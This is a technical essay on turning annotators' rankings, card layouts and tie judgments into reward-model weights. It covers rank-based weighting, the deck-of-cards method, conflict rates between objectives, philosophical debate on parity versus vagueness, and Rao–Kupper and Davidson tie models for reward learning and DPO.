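
For three factors, this is the average of the three corners. Accuracy gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611, caution gets (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278, and brevity gets (1/3)/3 = 0.111. P scores 0.611 and Q scores 0.389, which matches Ana's preference but not Ben's.

If the developer draws compatible weights uniformly at random, P is better for three quarters of the draws, as it is at the centroid. This is because the line on which accuracy has a weight of one half cuts off a quarter of the small triangle's area. The line runs from the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) to a point on the opposite side, a quarter of the way from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1, 0, 0). For problems with more factors or more complicated statements, Corrente and colleagues estimate such shares by sampling.

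But real annotators may not be spread uniformly over the triangle, so the three-quarters figure may not apply to them. If most people who rank accuracy first are like Ben and care about the other factors nearly as much, the centroid will be wrong for most of them.

Wang also lists other formulas that turn a ranking into weights. Rank-reciprocal weights are proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and rank-sum weights to 3, 2 and 1:

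| Formula | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | P by 0.222 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | P by 0.091 |
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | Exact tie |

Another option is to plan for the worst case. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) uses the least favourable utilities consistent with what a person has said. In a simple version for the rice question, we only need to check the corners of the small triangle. P is worth at least 1/3 at every corner, while Q is worth nothing at (1, 0, 0), so P wins again. Ben would disagree with all of these rules. No rule that uses only the ranking could be right for both him and Ana, because they gave the same ranking.

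A little more information can be enough to tell which option an annotator prefers, even without exact weights. The first of Wang's works discusses statements about differences, ratios and minimum weights. Suppose Ben says that accuracy has 0.1 more weight than caution. His weight on accuracy must then be between 0.40 and 0.55, so he could still prefer either P or Q. If he adds that brevity has a weight of at least 0.15, his weight on accuracy can be at most 0.475, so the developer knows that he prefers Q.

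### The deck-of-cards method

Hardly anyone thinks about their preferences in differences of 0.1. The deck-of-cards method lets people show the gaps between factors by laying out cards. Costa, Figueira and Borbinha (2019), in *A multiple criteria nominal classification method in a web-based platform*, describe the procedure, which for reward factors would go as follows:

1. The person gets one card for each factor and puts the cards in order of importance. Equally important factors share a place.
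2. They put blank cards between neighbouring places. No blank card means the smallest gap, one means a gap twice as large, two means three times as large, and so on.
3. They say how many times as important the top place is as the bottom one. This ratio is called $z$.

Number the places from the bottom up, and let $e_i$ be the number of blank cards between places $i$ and $i+1$. The bottom place gets a weight of 1, and place $k$ out of $m$ gets

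$$1 + u\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(e_i+1), \qquad\text{where}\quad u=\frac{z-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(e_i+1)}.$$

Suppose Ben puts two blank cards between brevity and caution and one between caution and accuracy, and says that accuracy is 2.25 times as important as brevity. The gaps are three units and two units, so each unit is 1.25/5 = 0.25. The weights are 1, 1.75 and 2.25, which rescale to his actual weights of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. Ana would put down one blank card and then two, give a ratio of 6, and get weights of 1, 3 and 6. Cy would put accuracy and caution in the same place and give a ratio of 2.

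Costa and colleagues used the method to match recruits to branches of the Portuguese Army's Special Forces. An expert in selecting candidates worked with three soldiers to weight nine criteria separately for each kind of force. For commandos, physical fitness got a weight of 1, five criteria got 2.2 each, intelligence got 3.4, and personality and medical condition got 4 each. Fitness came last because recruits improve it quite easily in training, a reason that could not be seen from the ranking alone.

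The group had more trouble with the ratio. For paratroopers, they hesitated between 6 and 8, started with 8 and settled on 6. This kind of uncertainty can change a decision. If Ben laid out the same cards, the developer's conclusion about him would switch at a ratio of 3.5. He would still come out as preferring Q with a ratio of 3, but a ratio of 4 would raise his weight on accuracy to 0.51 and the developer would conclude that he prefers P.

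Corrente and colleagues apply the cards to whole options instead of criteria, then look for the weights that best reproduce the gaps. An annotator would rank P, Q and R together with an imaginary response worth nothing. Ben could put six blank cards between the worthless response and R, one between R and P, and one between P and Q. R is then worth 7 units, P 9 and Q 11. Since R has only caution, P has only accuracy, and Q has caution and brevity, the weights on accuracy, caution and brevity must be in the ratio 9 : 7 : 4, which again gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Their method also allows for people who can't say exactly how many cards belong in a gap.

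This variant is closer to what annotators already do, because they judge responses rather than factors in the abstract. But it needs the strength of each preference, which most developers discard even when annotators record it.

### Asking about trade-offs directly

A developer can also ask annotators for their exchange rates directly. For caution, the developer would ask how accurate a response with no other merit must be to be as good as a response with full caution and nothing else. Ana would answer 0.3/0.6 = 0.50, and Ben would answer 0.35/0.45 = 0.78. Asked the same question about brevity, Ana would answer 0.17 and Ben 0.44. Since the weights sum to 1, each annotator's two answers determine all three of their weights.

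This assumes that accuracy has intermediate levels and that people know what an accuracy of 0.78 looks like. It would be easier to show them actual responses at several levels and ask which they prefer, changing the level until they switch. Each answer rules out part of the small triangle. The choice between P and Q does the same, since it cuts the triangle along the line that separates Ana from Ben.

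### Importance needs a stated range

Since weights depend on the units, all these methods need a fixed scale for each factor. Changing the scale can even change the ranking. If accuracy ran from 0 to 10, Ben's weight on it would fall to 0.045, and the order of his weights would become caution, brevity, accuracy, although he would make the same choices.

To avoid this, the developer can ask about the whole range of each factor, from its worst level to its best. But somebody still has to decide what the best level is. In the example, full caution means a warning about food poisoning. Suppose the developer extends the scale so that full caution also requires storage temperatures and a list of symptoms, and the old warning now scores only 0.5. If the additions are worth as much to people as the warning was, going from no caution to full caution is worth twice what it was before. The weights,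 rescaled to sum to 1, are now:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Ben | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Ben now ranks caution first, and Ana ranks it equal to accuracy. Neither has changed their mind. Ana still prefers P and Ben still prefers Q, but their factor rankings now differ. The rank-order centroid now predicts Ben's preference correctly. With caution first, accuracy second and brevity third, it scores P at 0.28 and Q at 0.42.

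So "Is accuracy more important to you than caution?" is incomplete. It is better to ask whether going from the wrong figure to the right one matters more than going from no warning to a full one. In the army study, the cards could show the scale's unit and a short description of the criterion, which helps with this problem.

### Weights matter only where factors conflict

If one response is at least as good as another on every factor and better on at least one, every annotator with positive weights prefers it. Ana and Ben can disagree only when each response is better on at least one factor, so it makes sense to check how often that happens before estimating anyone's weights.

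In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether such a check can predict when a language model needs an adjustable trade-off. They always paired helpfulness with a second factor, and measured a conflict rate and a correlation before training. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in which the two factors favour different responses. The correlation shows whether the starting model's more helpful answers also score higher on the second factor. They then trained models at several relative weights with a two-objective version of direct preference optimisation, and checked whether both scores were higher than the starting model's.

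| Second factor | Who scored the data | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Length | People | −0.16 | 23% | One |
| Brevity | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
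| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

(The rows for length and brevity use the same data in opposite directions, which is why their conflict rates add up to 100%.)

The measurements worked well on the data that people scored. Helpfulness and correctness almost never conflicted, so two people who care only about those factors could disagree on at most 3% of the pairs, whatever their weights. One model can serve both people, and Tsoi and Dönmez say that offering them an adjustable trade-off would be a "false choice". Brevity conflicted with helpfulness, and the trained models got better on one and worse on the other.

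On the data that GPT-4 scored, high correlations and fairly low conflict rates suggested that both factors could improve together, but every model got worse on the second. Rambling seems to have caused much of the problem. Some models wrote around 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated phrases. When the researchers generated the answers again with a control on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. This could mean that the answers were better or only that the reward model used for scoring penalises repetition, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

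The successful predictions also come from only five settings on one dataset, with a single training run at each weight and a small, old model (LLaMA-2-7B). A reward model scored all the results. The measurements take little enough compute to be worth making, but a developer would still have to check what the trained models write.

When factors do conflict, training a separate model for every possible set of weights would take a lot of compute. Tsoi and Dönmez tried merging the parameters of two models trained at neighbouring weights, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the factors. On average, the merged model came closer to a model trained at the target weight than the nearest existing model did. But it still fell well short on helpfulness when helpfulness was supposed to have nine tenths of the weight.

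A conflict rate also describes only the responses in the dataset. If nearly every accurate answer about leftover rice carries a warning, accuracy and caution will rarely conflict, and the annotators' choices will reveal little about how they weigh the two. The trained model may later write answers like P and Q, where the better answer depends on those weights.

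## What a tie can mean

Cy gives accuracy and caution a weight of 0.4 each and brevity a weight of 0.2. P has only accuracy and R has only caution, so both are worth 0.4 to him and he has no preference between them. Any strict ranking of the factors would put either accuracy or caution ahead of the other, which would imply a preference between P and R that he doesn't have. If a form requires a strict ranking, he might put accuracy first just to get past the question. The rank-order centroid would then give accuracy a weight of 0.611 and caution 0.278, and the developer would predict that he prefers P to R by a third of the full scale.

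Rankings that allow ties solve this problem. For three factors there are 13 such rankings: the 6 strict ones, 3 in which two factors share first place, 3 in which two share last place, and 1 in which all three are equal. In the weight triangle, these are the insides of the six small triangles, the six line segments between them, and the centre. Cy is on the segment where accuracy and caution tie above brevity.

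To count the rankings of $K$ factors, choose which $j$ factors share first place and then rank the rest:

$$a_K=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\,a_{K-j},\qquad a_0=1.$$

| Factors | Strict rankings | Rankings with ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 |

The additional rankings take up no area in the triangle, so randomly drawn weights would practically never land on one. But people don't choose their priorities at random, and it is normal for someone to say that two factors matter equally.

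### Five reasons for "no preference"

When a dataset records no preference between two responses, any of the following may have happened:

1. The person gives two factors equal weight, as Cy does when he compares P and R.
2. The responses reach equal totals through different factors. For Ana, a response with half accuracy and nothing else is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is also what R is worth to her, although her weights on accuracy and caution are far apart.
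3. The difference is too small to notice. Cy would value a response slightly more for being two words shorter, if he could tell.
4. The person cannot compare the responses. Take a fourth annotator, Dee, who is torn between Ana's weights and Ben's. P is better by Ana's weights and Q is better by Ben's, and Dee has no view on which weights are right.
5. Annotators disagree and their answers cancel out. Ana votes for P and Ben votes for Q, so the count is even, though neither of them is indifferent.

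Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate the last case from the others, because annotators who all choose "tie" agree. The HelpSteer2 dataset originally gave only the mean of five annotators' scores, which hides this difference, but a later release includes the individual annotations. Xu and colleagues also argue that ties are not noise, because some options are roughly equivalent and others are incomparable. However, the three labels they discuss (first better, second better, tie) would still put Cy and Dee in the same category.

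### Testing a tie with a small improvement

Suppose Dee reports no preference between P and Q. The developer trims some of the rambling from P, raising its brevity from 0 to 0.2, and then trims it again. Dee prefers each shorter version to the one before, because brevity has a positive weight in both sets of weights.

| Response | Value by Ana's weights | Value by Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.45 |
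| P, trimmed once | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P, trimmed twice | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Dee is still torn after the first trim, so P and Q were not exactly equal in value to her. If they had been, anything better than P would also have been better than Q. Cy's tie between P and R was exact, so the slightest improvement to either one breaks it. Trimming P once makes it worth 0.44 to him, against 0.40 for R, and he now prefers P.

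The developer has to run this test on one person at a time. If Ana and Ben vote on the trimmed P and Q, their votes still tie, so their pooled answers look just like Dee's. Annotators also choose partly at random, so one failure to prefer the improved response is weak evidence.

### Unnoticeable differences that add up

Perhaps Dee can't detect small differences in value, which would explain her answers more simply than an inability to compare. Indifference need not be transitive, as the economist Armstrong argued early on. The standard illustration comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). In the version given in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, starting at one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time. The person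 can't tell any cup from the next, but still prefers the first to the last.

The same can happen between R and Q, which differ only in brevity. Suppose there are nine responses between them, each a tenth of the brevity scale shorter than the last. Each step is worth 0.02 to Cy. If he notices only differences above 0.05, he has no preference between any two neighbours, but he prefers Q to R because the whole distance is worth 0.2. A developer who treated every "no preference" as exact equality would conclude that Q and R are equally good.

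Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. They satisfy three conditions, here in the version that Scott and Suppes later gave:

- Nothing beats itself.
- If $w$ beats $x$ and $y$ beats $z$, then $w$ beats $z$ or $y$ beats $x$.
- If $w$ beats $x$ and $x$ beats $y$, then every option $z$ either loses to $w$ or beats $y$.

Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, these conditions hold exactly when there are a reward $r$ and a threshold $\delta > 0$ such that

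$$y \succ y' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad r(y) > r(y')+\delta.$$

Strict preferences in a semiorder are still transitive. If one response beats a second by more than $\delta$ and the second beats a third by more than $\delta$, the first beats the third by more than $2\delta$. A semiorder has only one reward, so it can't produce Tversky's cycles, which need a second factor.

The third condition shows that a threshold can't explain Dee's answers. She noticed both trims, so each would have to be worth more than $\delta$, and the two together more than $2\delta$. Q can be at most $\delta$ better than the original P, because she didn't prefer it. The twice-trimmed P should therefore beat Q by more than $\delta$, but Dee is still torn between them. One noticeable trim is enough to rule out exact equality, but it takes both to rule out a simple threshold.

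### A fourth relation, or only vagueness?

The philosopher Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that options like P and Q can often be compared, though it would be natural to call them incomparable for Dee. She argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't exhaust the possible results, and adds a fourth relation, "on a par". A career in accounting and one in skydiving, for instance, may be on a par. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case as an argument by elimination.

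In the small-improvement argument, Mozart seems neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. If they were equally creative, a slightly more creative Mozart would be ahead of Michelangelo. He would not clearly be ahead, so the two are not equally creative.

The next step, the chaining argument, is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable. Michelangelo is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad composer. The argument uses an imagined series of composers from Talentlessi up to Mozart, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Chang's premise is that such a small change cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Since Michelangelo is comparable with Talentlessi, he must then be comparable with everyone in the series, including Mozart.

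Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this is a sorites, the kind of argument that starts from "removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap" and ends with a heap of no grains. He thinks that "comparable" is vague in the same way as "heap". If it is precise, he argues, the chaining argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against an opponent. Andersson (2015), in *Parity and Comparability*, also worries about this step. According to Chang, he objects that every large difference consists of many small ones, so the premise already assumes that everything is comparable. She answers that the premise holds only in certain cases, such as Mozart and Michelangelo, and asks readers to think of cases for themselves, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

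The most popular alternative to parity is the view that these cases are vague. John Broome and many others hold that there is no definite fact about which of two such careers is better, just as there may be no definite fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, Dee's idea of a better answer is imprecise, and Ana's and Ben's weights are two ways to make it precise.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, gives two reasons against this. First, we can settle a vague case by stipulation. If we stipulate that the man counts as bald, nothing remains to find out. But if someone undecided between banking and interior design stipulates that banking is better, the question of how the careers compare is still open. Defenders of vagueness attribute this sense of an open question to anxiety about high stakes. Chang replies that the question also stays open for a teacher deciding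 which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, where hardly anything is at stake.

The second reason concerns a series of choices. Someone picks interior design over banking, then gives it up for the same banking job without its year-end bonus, ending up with something worse than they could have had. Vagueness theorists consider this a mistake, because every precise meaning of "better" is transitive and ranks the job with the bonus above the one without. Broome writes that such a person "necessarily does something wrong". Chang considers the series rationally permissible, and thinks the freedom to change direction at some loss is part of what hard choices are for. But whether such a series is permissible is the point in dispute, so this argument seems weaker than the first.

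On both views, Dee isn't indifferent between P and Q, and one exact set of weights would misdescribe her. The views differ on whether a developer fitting a reward model may choose weights for her. If her standard is only vague, the developer may make it precise with any weights between Ana's and Ben's, but if P and Q are on a par, choosing weights doesn't settle how they compare.

A form without a "no preference" option causes problems on either view. Dee might choose Q over the trimmed P one day and the original P over Q the next, while always preferring the trimmed P to the original. These three choices form a cycle, which no reward function can reproduce. A developer would probably treat one of the choices as an error, though on Chang's view none of them has to be one.

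### What an exact tie reveals about the weights

A strict choice of $y$ over $y'$ gives an inequality on the weights, and an exact tie gives an equation:

$$\sum_k w_k\,[s_k(y)-s_k(y')] > 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_k w_k\,[s_k(y)-s_k(y')] = 0.$$

In the triangle, the inequality holds at every point on one side of a line, and the equation holds only on the line itself. If two equations give lines that cross, only the point where they cross satisfies both.

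Cy's tie between P and R means that his weights for accuracy and caution, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are equal. Suppose he is also indifferent between a response whose only merit is half a unit of caution and one whose only merit is a full unit of brevity. Then $0.5\,w_2 = w_3$, where $w_3$ is his weight for brevity. Since the weights sum to 1, $w_2 + w_2 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$, and his weights are exactly (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). In general, determining the weights of $K$ factors this way takes $K-1$ ties, none of which follows from the others.

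Strict choices can put ever tighter limits on the difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$, but they can't show that the two are equal. If Cy prefers P to R when P is given a brevity of 0.1, and prefers R to P when R is given that brevity instead, then $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ by less than a tenth of $w_3$. A developer whose form has no tie option can use pairs of choices like these to approximate what a tie would show.

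The equations hold only if the ties are exact. If Cy doesn't notice differences up to 0.05, his two ties leave a range of 0.35 to 0.45 for accuracy, 0.36 to 0.44 for caution and 0.15 to 0.25 for brevity. They still narrow the possibilities to 0.8% of the triangle, which would take about seven strict choices even if each one halved the remaining area.

In the equations, Dee's lack of preference between P and Q becomes $w_1 = w_2 + w_3$, and her lack of preference between Q and the trimmed P becomes $w_1 + 0.2\,w_3 = w_2 + w_3$. Both can hold only if $w_3$ is zero, so the developer would wrongly conclude that Dee doesn't care about brevity, even though she preferred the shorter version of P each time.

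Some exact ties reveal nothing about the weights. If two responses have the same score on every factor, the equation is 0 = 0. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, make a similar distinction between pairs of responses on which principles conflict and pairs on which every principle is indifferent. They asked GPT-4o to judge pairs from two public safety datasets by 21 principles, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, one principle at a time. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response or all those with a preference favoured the same one. A tie in a conflicting pair shows how someone balances the principles. When the principles agree on a winner, a tie suggests instead that the annotator gives them no weight or missed the difference. (These shares depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and on its freedom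 to answer that neither response was clearly better.)

### Learning from experts who may answer "incomparable"

A developer could avoid mixing up Cy and Dee by giving them different buttons. Bianconi's master's thesis from the 2024–25 academic year, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, studies an expert who compares two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Bianconi knew of no earlier work on learning rewards from "incomparable" answers.

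The thesis replaces the single reward with a list of $d$ utilities. The probability of each answer depends on the list of differences between the two trajectories, $\Delta = (\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_d)$, and Bianconi proposes six properties that it should have:

1. If the first trajectory is far ahead on every utility, the expert almost certainly calls it better.
2. If it is far behind on every utility, the expert almost certainly calls it worse.
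3. As all the differences approach zero, "equally good" becomes certain.
4. If the first trajectory is far ahead on some utilities and far behind on the others, "incomparable" becomes almost certain.
5. If all the differences are the same, the probability of "incomparable" is zero.
6. Between any two of these extremes, the probabilities change in one direction only.

Bianconi then proves that no model with these properties has a convex training loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a training algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. Bradley–Terry has such a loss when the reward is a weighted sum. To see why convexity fails here, take two utilities with differences $(t, -t)$. By the fourth property, the probability of "incomparable" is close to 1 when $t$ is very large or very negative. By the fifth, it is 0 at $t = 0$. The loss for an "incomparable" answer is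 minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is close to zero at both ends and infinite at $t = 0$, and training could settle on the wrong side of this peak.

The first of Bianconi's models, Model A, gives each answer a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \Delta_i$ |
| Second is better | $-\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \Delta_i$ |
| Incomparable | $\sqrt d$ × the standard deviation of the $\Delta_i$ |
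| Equally good | a constant, $K$ |

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. With two utilities and $K = 1$, differences of (2, 2) give "first is better" a probability of 82%, and differences of (2, −2) give "incomparable" 78%. At (0, 0), "equally good" gets only 48% and "incomparable" gets 17%. Bianconi presents Model A as having all six properties, but an exponential is never zero, so no answer can have zero probability. Model A can therefore satisfy the third and fifth properties only approximately, with a large $K$.

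Model B uses a separate score for every combination of leads and deficits and behaves much like Model A. Model C gives "incomparable" a constant score, which makes the loss convex but leaves no way to distinguish "incomparable" from "equally good". Bianconi therefore drops "equally good" from Model C. The resulting model has the same form as an existing extension of Bradley–Terry for ties, with "incomparable" in place of "tie".

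In tests on 5,000 artificial comparisons, Models A and B could both imitate an expert that followed either model, while Model C imitated both experts poorly. Bianconi then generated 300 random paths through a five-by-five grid with three utilities and had simulated experts label all 44,850 pairs. Ten training runs of each model ended at almost the same loss: around 5,203 for Model A, with a standard deviation of about 1, and around 13,278 for Model B, with a standard deviation of 24. The hill in the loss may therefore matter little in practice, though all ten runs could also have reached the same wrong answer. No person labelled any of the data, so the experiments can't show whether people use the "incomparable" answer as the six properties require.

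The fourth property is also a strong assumption about people. When Ana compares P and Q, accuracy conflicts with the other two factors, but she still prefers P. If the three factors were the utilities, the model would predict that she answers "incomparable" more often as the conflict grows. It can describe her only if it treats her whole weighted sum as one utility. The number of utilities therefore has to match the number of things a person can't trade off against each other, which may be smaller than the number of factors they care about.

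A list of utilities also doesn't determine a single best policy. The methods that Bianconi has in mind look for a set of policies that no other policy beats on every utility, and someone still has to choose among them.

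## Statistical models that allow ties

With a choice sharpness of 10, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry model is 10 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 1, so Ben chooses Q over P 73% of the time. Suppose the form also has a "no preference" button and he sometimes presses it. The model gives that answer a probability of zero, so the developer has to discard it, convert it into something else or change the model. Around 1970, statisticians worked out two ways to change the model. Each adds a single parameter, which sets how common ties are.

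In the formulas below, $d$ is the difference in reward between responses $y$ and $y'$, scaled by the choice sharpness, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of choosing $y$ is $\sigma(d)$.

### A threshold around equality

Rao and Kupper published the first model in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retrace the reasoning, which starts from judges who cannot perceive small differences. Picture Ben forming an impression of how much better Q is than P. The impression is the true difference plus a random error with a logistic distribution. If he picks Q whenever the impression is above zero, his choices follow Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper add a threshold $\alpha$. Ben now picks Q only if the impression is above $\alpha$, picks P only if it is below $-\alpha$, and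 otherwise declares a tie:

$$\Pr(y \succ y')=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad \Pr(y' \succ y)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),\qquad \Pr(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(d-\alpha)-\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

If the difference and the threshold are both 1, Ben picks Q with probability $\sigma(0)$ = 0.50 and P with probability $\sigma(-2)$ = 0.12, which leaves 0.38 for a tie. Luce's semiorders have the same kind of threshold but no random error.

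### A tie probability based on both merits

The second model starts from the odds. The merit of a response is $\lambda = e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward with the sharpness included. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between two responses to equal the ratio of their merits. For Ben, Q should beat P 2.72 times as often as P beats Q, whether or not the form has a tie button. The Rao–Kupper model violates this because it gives Q a 0.50 probability of winning and P a 0.12 probability, a ratio of 4.19 when calculated before rounding.

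Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that keeps the axiom. He wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning, and only one formula satisfies both conditions. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write it as a set of proportions:

$$\Pr(y \succ y') : \Pr(y' \succ y) : \Pr(\text{tie}) \;=\; \lambda : \lambda' : \nu\sqrt{\lambda\lambda'}.$$

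With the tie parameter $\nu$ at 1, Ben's proportions for Q, P and a tie are 2.72 : 1 : 1.65. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31.

In both models, ties are most common when the two responses are equally good, but a parameter of 1 has a different effect in each. Equally good responses tie 46% of the time under Rao–Kupper with a threshold of 1, and 33% of the time under Davidson with a tie parameter of 1. As the difference in reward grows, ties become rare faster under Rao–Kupper. With the same parameters and a difference of 4, the tie probability is 4% under Rao–Kupper and 12% under Davidson.

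Telling which model describes an annotator takes a lot of data. One pair of responses isn't enough, because either model can reproduce any three proportions. For example, Ben's proportions under Rao–Kupper, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.38, also fit a Davidson model with a difference of 1.43 and a tie parameter of 1.56. Suppose the developer also shows him R, which he values at 0.35, so that his three values are evenly spaced. Between Q and R, the Rao–Kupper model predicts ties 22% of the time, and the Davidson model that fits the other two pairs predicts 26%. Reliably detecting that difference would take over a thousand comparisons of Q with R.

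Both models treat a tie as evidence that two rewards are close. This fits Cy, who values P and R equally, but neither model can represent Dee's inability to compare P with Q.

### Ties in longer rankings

Firth and colleagues' Davidson–Luce model extends Davidson's model to choices among three or more options. Any group of options can tie for first place, with probability proportional to a tie parameter times the geometric mean of its members' merits. Each group size has its own tie parameter.

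P and R are each worth 0.4 to Cy, and Q is worth 0.6. If his sharpness is 10 and every tie parameter is 1, Q has 7.39 times the merit of P or R. His choice has seven possible outcomes. Q comes first alone 42% of the time, ties for first with only P 15% of the time and with only R another 15%, and all three tie 11% of the time. The other three outcomes (P alone, R alone, and P tied with R) each have a probability of about 6%.

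A full ranking is a series of such choices, as in the Plackett–Luce model. Once Cy has put Q first, P and R remain, and they tie one time in three because they have equal merits. The ranking "Q first, then P and R together" therefore has a probability of 0.42/3, or 14%. The *PlackettLuce* package for the statistics language R implements this model and allows a tie at any stage. The number of possible outcomes grows quickly, since $n$ responses have $2^n-1$ possible groups of winners. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked up to nine responses at once, and with nine responses the first choice alone has 511 possible outcomes.

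### Dropping, splitting and forcing ties

Most developers keep the Bradley–Terry model and handle ties before fitting it. They can drop ties, count each as half a vote for each side, or force the annotator to choose. If an annotator with no preference flips a coin when forced to choose, the result is on average the same as counting half a vote for each side, but noisier.

Suppose the developer has enough of Ben's answers to know the three proportions exactly. Under Davidson, dropping the ties leaves 0.51 against 0.19, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1, the true difference. Under Rao–Kupper, it leaves 0.50 against 0.12, and the fit gives 1.43. Splitting the ties under Rao–Kupper gives 0.69 against 0.31, which shrinks the difference to 0.80, and under Davidson it shrinks to 0.66. The same calculation for larger differences gives:

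| True difference | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, ties split | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 2.52 |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proves that, under the Rao–Kupper model, splitting ties evenly between wins and losses always makes the fitted difference too close to zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$ with $\theta=e^{\alpha}$, which is 0.43 for a threshold of 1. Under Davidson's model, the error has no upper limit. As the true difference grows, ties become rare more slowly than losses do, so the ties counted as losses soon outnumber the real losses, and a true difference of 10 is fitted as 5.7.

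These errors have little effect on the estimate of what Ben cares about, because they scale all the values by nearly the same factor, and a uniform change of scale disappears when the developer rescales Ben's weights to sum to 1. For example, under Rao–Kupper with ties dropped, 1 becomes 1.43 and 2 becomes 2.74, which is close to the 2.86 that uniform scaling would give. The scale matters more in reinforcement learning, where the rewards are balanced against a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Inflating every reward by 43% has the same effect as making that penalty 30% weaker.

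The error also grows with the annotator's threshold. If Ben had a threshold of 2, he would declare a tie 68% of the time, and dropping those ties would give a difference of 1.74. A developer who pools annotators with different thresholds and drops the ties will therefore treat the least perceptive annotators, who have the highest thresholds, as having the strongest preferences.

Annotators who are forced to choose between responses they would call tied may still favour one of them. In Rao and Kupper's account, Ben has an impression of which response is better even when it is too weak to reach the threshold. If he follows that impression when forced to choose, he picks Q in 61% of the cases he would have called ties. His choices overall then follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the fit recovers the difference of 1. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* assumes that annotators decide these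 cases by coin flip, and its result depends on that assumption. A developer could test the assumption by letting annotators declare a tie and then asking them to choose anyway. If those second answers lean towards the response that wins more often in the clear choices, forcing a choice does little harm.

How to treat ties therefore depends on how they arise. If they follow Davidson's model, dropping them wastes data but doesn't bias the result. If they come from a threshold, dropping them exaggerates the differences, and it is better to model them. If Dee produced them, splitting them makes P and Q look equally good, which she would deny.

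Splitting ties at least preserves the order of the items in a common design, where every item meets every other equally often. Firth and colleagues note that Davidson's model uses only the total number of ties and each item's wins plus half its ties. In this design, the fitted merits put the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. A leaderboard that needs only an order can therefore split ties safely in such a tournament, but a reward model also needs the sizes of the differences.

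### Training on ties

To train a reward model on ties, a developer can keep the usual loss and add "tie" to the possible answers. Suppose the current estimate of Ben's difference is 1, with a Rao–Kupper threshold of 1. Answering Q pushes the estimate up with a strength of 0.50, answering P pushes it down with a strength of 0.88, and a tie pushes it down towards zero with a strength of 0.38. Weighted by how often Ben gives each answer, the upward push is 0.25 and the two downward pushes also total 0.25, so the estimate stays at 1.

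The same losses work for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Its reward difference comes from how far training has changed the probabilities of the two responses:

$$d=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. When there is a clear preference, training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other. When there is a tie, training pushes $d$ back to zero, where the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as under the reference model.

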